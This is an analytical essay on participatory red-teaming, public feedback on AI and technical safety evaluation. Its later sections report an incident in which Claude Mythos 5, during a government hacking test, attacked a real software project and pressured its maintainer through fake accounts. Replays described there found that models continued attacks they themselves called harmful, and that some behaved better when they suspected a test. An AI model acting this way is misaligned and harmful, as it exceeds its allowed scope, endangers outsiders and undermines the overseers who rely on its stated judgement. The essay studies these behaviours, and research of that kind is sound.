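Singh and two of the report's co-authors have since connected these events to an older dispute about democracy. In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to hold an informed opinion on every public question. He wanted experts to do most of the governing and the public to give or withhold its support. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that experts should do the investigating, but thought they would end up serving the few unless ordinary people could tell them what was needed. He thought a public forms when people find that they share a problem and organise to deal with it.

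Drawing on 28 interviews, the three authors distinguish two uses of public feedback. Developers turn instrumental feedback into data, metrics or rules to improve a system. Deliberative feedback is public discussion that is itself part of overseeing a technology and those who control it. The authors consider both necessary. They call the temporary groups that form around feedback exercises "experimental publics."

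Adversarial Nibbler is their example of instrumental feedback, since its participants supplied prompts and labels that developers could use to make image generators safer. The Greenwood event, in February 2024, was less instrumental. SeedAI, one of the nonprofits behind the DEF CON contest, ran it with the local organisation Black Tech Street as "purple-teaming," which is more collaborative than red-teaming. Participants tried uses that mattered to them, such as asking a model for a plan to launch their own business idea. DEF CON mixed the two approaches, with fixed categories of failure but open participation.

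Both uses can begin with the same model response. At Greenwood, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. A developer could record this as a gap in the training data, while the people in the room could ask why so little of that history is online and whether they want others to learn it from a company's model.

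The distinction is useful, but "deliberative" is too strong a word for what these events achieved. Oversight requires somebody who can demand an answer, a role that Singh's earlier work on impact assessment gives to a forum. Participants at Greenwood could discuss a model and learn from one another, but they had no power over the company that made it.

### Objections from inside the room

Some of the best objections to public red-teaming come from people who took part in it. Zuri, a student at DEF CON, liked the idea of changing who has power over AI, but she also suspected that companies which appear to be listening to communities are "just harvesting data," perhaps from people who don't realise what they are giving away. One reply is that participants learn something, meet experts and sometimes change their plans. Another student said that many of her peers meant to go back to college and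 work on generative models. The organisers also published a dataset of the conversations, so the companies don't have it to themselves. These are real benefits, but they don't answer the complaint about consent and payment. Anthropic's crowdworkers at least got paid. Singh and his co-authors wanted affected people to be paid for their contribution to impact assessments in their 2021 work on the subject, and the same reasoning seems to apply to red-teaming.

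A participant at Greenwood thought the event had overwhelmed beginners, comparing it to giving "caviar to a baby," and wanted organisers to build up people's skills in stages. That would answer the objection, but it would take more time and money than a single event usually has.

A risk expert called Samantha, who had helped to organise such an event, raised a more basic doubt. She said that the public doesn't care about the details of AI development: "they just want to be protected." This is close to Lippmann's view, and it is probably true of many people. But experts still need the public, because protecting people requires knowing what they regard as harm.

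Volunteers also don't represent the public. The organisers of DEF CON recruited community college students to widen the mix, but people who queue to attack a chatbot at a security conference are still unusual. An expert in auditing algorithms replied that people like her are even less representative of users. That is a fair defence when the aim is to find new failures, since one person can find one, but not when the aim is to learn how common a failure is or what most people think of it. Singh and his co-authors avoid part of this problem by denying that there is one public with one interest, but if they are right, no single event can represent the public.

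The most serious objection is that participation may change nothing. David could not tell whether the developers had changed anything in response to his team's work. They had told him only that they might use the prompts to update their safety filters. Will called some red-teaming a waste of time because developers have no process for acting on the results. One interviewee proposed that companies publish as much of what red-teamers find as they safely can. Singh and colleagues are more cautious, because compulsory publication might encourage companies to run easy tests and early disclosure can help attackers. They see a possible model in computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish.

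Such a procedure would make findings harder to hide, but it would not oblige anyone to fix the problems. Friedler and colleagues had already asked for resources to be committed before any red-teaming begins, but two years of research did not produce a way to compel that commitment, so the objection stands.

### Can participation scale?

A model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, and a few hundred volunteers can read only some of them. Hiring more people creates other problems. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned more by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, with little thought about whether the attack was useful. Developers have therefore turned to automation. In a 2022 experiment at Google DeepMind, one language model wrote prompts for another, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. The researchers tested roughly ten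 times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers had, and found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the training data. But people first had to train the classifier to recognise offensive replies.

That prior judgement is easy to overlook. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of hostile prompts. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through an immense space of possible prompts. They cared about coverage of that space, variety of prompts and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a forbidden answer. The other two treated red-teaming as detecting inappropriate content, which they scored against predefined labels. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts and replies rather than longer conversations.

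Both approaches require someone to define a forbidden answer first. A faster search will then find more of what the scorer can already detect. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. For instance, dieting advice that is harmless to one person might be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

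The samples partly explain the sharp contrast with Data & Society's interviewees, who talked at length about who should define harm. All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The researchers found them through public datasets and papers on text models. Their answers are good evidence about the people who build openly available tests, but much weaker evidence about red teams inside companies.

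Samiksha, a health benchmark from India, is designed to use automated scoring at scale without leaving engineers to define failure. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues developed it with civil-society organisations and community members (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026), and used it to examine how multilingual models handle the health questions people in those communities ask. Community feedback informs what the benchmark covers, how the team builds it and how it scores answers. Automated scoring then applies those criteria to far more answers than the community could read.

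Samiksha's consultation is a strong form of instrumental feedback, because people outside the developer help define failure as well as supplying examples of it. It is also a practical reply to the claim that participation can't scale, since the benchmark can be used to score a growing number of answers. But another region or language would probably need its own consultation, and so might the same community once its needs change. The people consulted influence the scoring but gain no say in what happens next, so a developer can still release a model that does badly on Samiksha.

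## How the argument relates to technical AI safety evaluation

The people consulted for Samiksha helped decide what counts as a bad health answer. Evaluators who test whether a model can break into a computer network see less need to consult anyone, since the model either gets in or doesn't. Such tests are part of technical safety evaluation, in which AI developers, government institutes and specialist evaluators assess what a model can do and how it tends to behave, focusing on severe risks. Singh and his co-authors have mostly criticised how people talk about AI safety rather than these tests, and it isn't obvious how far their criticism applies to the tests.

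### The language of safety

In their 2025 report on red-teaming, Singh and colleagues object to treating AI and society as separate adversaries. They find this view in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in milder worries about what AI will do to jobs, elections or science. Both present AI as an outside force from which society needs protection. If Singh is right that no system is purely technical, this picture is mistaken, because companies, workers and users are already part of the system that supposedly threatens them.

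The objection works well against some of the milder claims. "AI threatens jobs", for example, leaves out the employer who decides whether to replace anyone. The objection is much weaker against claims about extinction, because showing that a danger has social causes doesn't make it any smaller. Nuclear reactors can melt down even though people design and run them.

In their work on experimental publics, Singh, Jacob Metcalf and Borhane Blili-Hamelin accept that the language of safety and risk management helps people deal with direct harms, such as toxic output, but argue that it can hide questions about power, responsibility and inequality. They compare AI with industrial machinery that raised output and put people out of work. The machines did what their owners wanted, so an inspector looking for malfunctions would have found none. Similarly, many artists object that developers trained image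 generators on their work without consent or payment, and making the generators' output safer would not settle that complaint.

The three authors therefore want both public and expert evaluation, which they describe as complementary. In the deliberative use of public feedback, members of the public can point out harms that arise in particular settings and challenge the assumptions behind a design. They think closed expert testing makes developers accountable to regulators but not to the people affected.

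### Chatbots as emotional support

The most concrete recent case is the use of chatbots for comfort. In December 2025, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, that large language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. Many developers market chatbots as wellness or companionship products, which helps them avoid the rules for medical devices. The FDA distinguishes between software that isn't a device, low-risk functions for which it chooses not to enforce the rules, and mental health devices that it must review before they go on sale. A chatbot that is marketed for wellness but acts like a therapist fits these categories badly.

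According to Singh and colleagues, everyday use complicates three ideas on which the FDA relies:

- "Intended use" is roughly the purpose for which a maker offers a product. It is a poor guide when people use a general chatbot as a confidant.
- "Benefit-risk" means weighing the good a device is likely to do against the harm. Users come to depend on chatbots in ways that look very different from their use of older digital health devices, and the constant availability that comforts someone at 2 a.m. may also deepen the dependence.
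- "Postmarket performance" is how a device does once people are using it. With a chatbot, that includes what happens over months of conversation that no reviewer saw before release.

They recommend that the FDA adapt its frameworks to devices that work through open-ended, relational conversation. The agency may be receptive to part of this, since it had already asked for public comment on how to evaluate AI systems after deployment.

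Singh and the anthropologist Livia Garofalo had made more specific proposals a few months earlier in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, an opinion article directed mainly at the companies. They want a chatbot's duties to depend on the conversation rather than on how the chatbot is labeled. When a user shows signs of self-harm or psychosis, they say, the system should stop reinforcing delusions and connect the person to human help. It should also keep a record, which independent reviewers could examine, of the risks it detected and how it responded. They would count sycophancy that feeds a fantasy as a safety failure.

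The article opens with two men who had been talking to chatbots. Allan Brooks spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and Thongbue Wongbandue left home to meet a woman who did not exist. Singh and Garofalo argue that attachment builds through repeated interactions, so a test that scores single answers could miss it. A hundred friendly replies might together help to persuade someone of something false, even if each is harmless by itself. Such a test would also miss the distress that many users reported when OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model without warning, because that harm came from losing the product.

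Two news stories show what can happen, but not how often or whether chatbots do more harm than good. Singh and Garofalo acknowledge that some users have few other options at the moment they need help. Technical evaluators could also fix part of the problem themselves by simulating long conversations. They would still need to know which patterns to look for, and interviewing users is a good way to find out.

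Even a very long simulation would miss some effects. In *Artificial intelligence is mental*, a commentary in *Big Data & Society*, Vecchione and Singh (2025) warn that chatbots could disrupt therapists' work and make their incomes less secure. Evaluators won't find that harm by reading transcripts, because the therapist isn't in the conversation.

### Objections from technical safety

Whether a model can do a dangerous task doesn't depend on who is asked. If it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, consulting the bank's customers won't change that. Singh's colleagues Chen and Metcalf concede much of this when they call technical analysis necessary. Evaluators do choose how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how long it may work, and overly tight limits can make a capable model look safe. But experts can usually tell which choices are better without public input.

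The objection is weaker when the question is what people should do about a model's capabilities, rather than what those capabilities are. Someone must decide how much dangerous capability is acceptable in a released model, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be heard, as do people put at risk by a test itself. This reply is this reference's own, though it uses the premise that people who expose others to harm owe them an account.

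A second objection is that a catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to consult. The red-teaming report begins to answer this by drawing on accident research, including Charles Perrow's work on normal accidents and Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch decision. The routines that these researchers blame for a disaster exist before it happens, so an investigator can study them in advance, for instance by asking engineers which warnings they have learned to ignore.

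That answer works for failures that begin inside an organisation, but it is incomplete. Perrow and Vaughan knew the outcomes of the cases they studied, so they could work backwards to the routines that mattered. Someone studying an AI company today has to guess which routines matter. And if the danger is that a model behaves well under observation and badly elsewhere, interviews with staff may not reveal it, because the staff may not know.

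Participation is also slow, and developers may release another model before a community has finished discussing the last one. One way to address this is to automate scoring against criteria that a community has helped to set, as in Samiksha. A further reply, again this reference's own, is that the most important public decisions needn't concern individual models. People could decide in advance what risks a test may impose on outsiders, and evaluators could then apply that rule to every model. But in an emergency, when a model is doing damage, whoever can stop it should do so and explain afterwards.

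### A test that reached outsiders

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, provides a test case for both sides of the argument. The analysis is this reference's own, not Singh's.

In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press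 the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it.

AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The journalist Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the maintainer rejected the code. So a stranger's ordinary caution was one of the safeguards against the test causing harm.

Singh's questions fit this case well. The test was meant to measure a model's skill at hacking, and the people who chose the conditions did not bear all the risk. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to learn what they can do. It does so for good reason, since a restricted test might underestimate a dangerous model, but the maintainer never agreed to be exposed to that risk. The case also counts against separating the lab cleanly from society, because the simulated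 network was connected to everyone else's computers.

This doesn't mean that AISI needed a public consultation. Any competent security engineer could have pointed out that a hacking test with open internet access might reach strangers, and the remedy was largely technical. AISI has since worked on containment and monitoring, and it now holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Outsiders might have pushed AISI to consider this risk earlier. If AISI had asked software maintainers whether they minded being within reach of the test, they would probably have asked what would stop it from reaching them.

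#### What the replays found

Technical investigation explained the model's conduct far better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a report by AISI researchers, recreated the episode with no connection to the real internet. When a model's working context fills up during a long task, the system condenses the earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue its task in simulation and, separately, asked it direct questions about the situation.

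With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked under conditions where they also answered that attacking would harm real people.

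Public discussion could not have found this gap, and a questionnaire given to the model would have missed it too, because the model's answers were reassuring. The researchers had to vary one thing at a time and compare the model's answers with its actions. They suspect "motivated reasoning" because the model tended to give bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid reasons they recorded favored that conclusion. They also suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of the training.

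Järviniemi and colleagues then ran 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 4.8 might have attacked more often in a longer test, since it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

The replay results also depended on how the researchers defined continuing to attack and how they worded their questions. They counted a model as continuing if it completed a harmful action, attempted one or prepared for one. Counting only completed actions would have produced a lower rate. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct. Singh describes this kind of dependence on human choices, and the researchers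 addressed it by reporting the alternatives. The dependence doesn't make the main finding arbitrary, because Mythos 5 showed the gap under both questions.

The newer Claude models attacked much less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The drop in attacks may therefore reflect better recognition of tests as well as better conduct, and the researchers can't separate the two. This is a problem of construct validity that wider participation would do little to solve. GPT-6 Astra posed a related problem, since in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

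#### Who examined the evidence

AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published an analysis. A few researchers from both organisations could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive information redacted. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. This is considerably more outside scrutiny than Facebook's assessment in Myanmar received.

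Still, AISI designed the test, allowed the risk and led much of the inquiry, so it was partly judging itself. METR's review helps, although publishing a critical report isn't the same as having the power to impose consequences. The arrangement for sharing transcripts covers the two investigating organisations and METR, but not the people the model targeted. There may be good reasons to keep the full transcripts of an attempted attack from most people, but investigators could still ask those affected what happened to them and what they would need before accepting a similar risk again.

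### Where the two approaches meet

The two approaches are less sharply divided in practice than in argument. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, defined red-teaming broadly enough to cover both. As Singh and colleagues quote it, the definition included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. A tester checking whether a model produces racist stereotypes and one checking whether it would help with a cyberattack could both have claimed to be red-teaming under this definition.

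People from the two fields also meet directly. In 2025 Data & Society held a panel that included Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, which brought a developer into a discussion that Singh's interviewees had often conducted from outside. Sociotechnical researchers also took part in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-convened group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, and researchers have studied their position there. Critics can make their case in these settings, but taking part doesn't give them the power to change a test or delay a release.

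The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities from a 2025 conference, goes further by including downstream impact assessment in the field. This assessment covers a model's effects after release, both on its users and on people affected by others' use of it. Chatbots used for comfort are an obvious candidate. Interviewers could find out how users become dependent on them, technical evaluators could build simulations to measure how often a model encourages dependence, and follow-up studies could check whether models that do well in simulation are better for their users. Someone would still have to decide how much dependence is too much, and users who find a chatbot comforting may disagree with their therapists about that.
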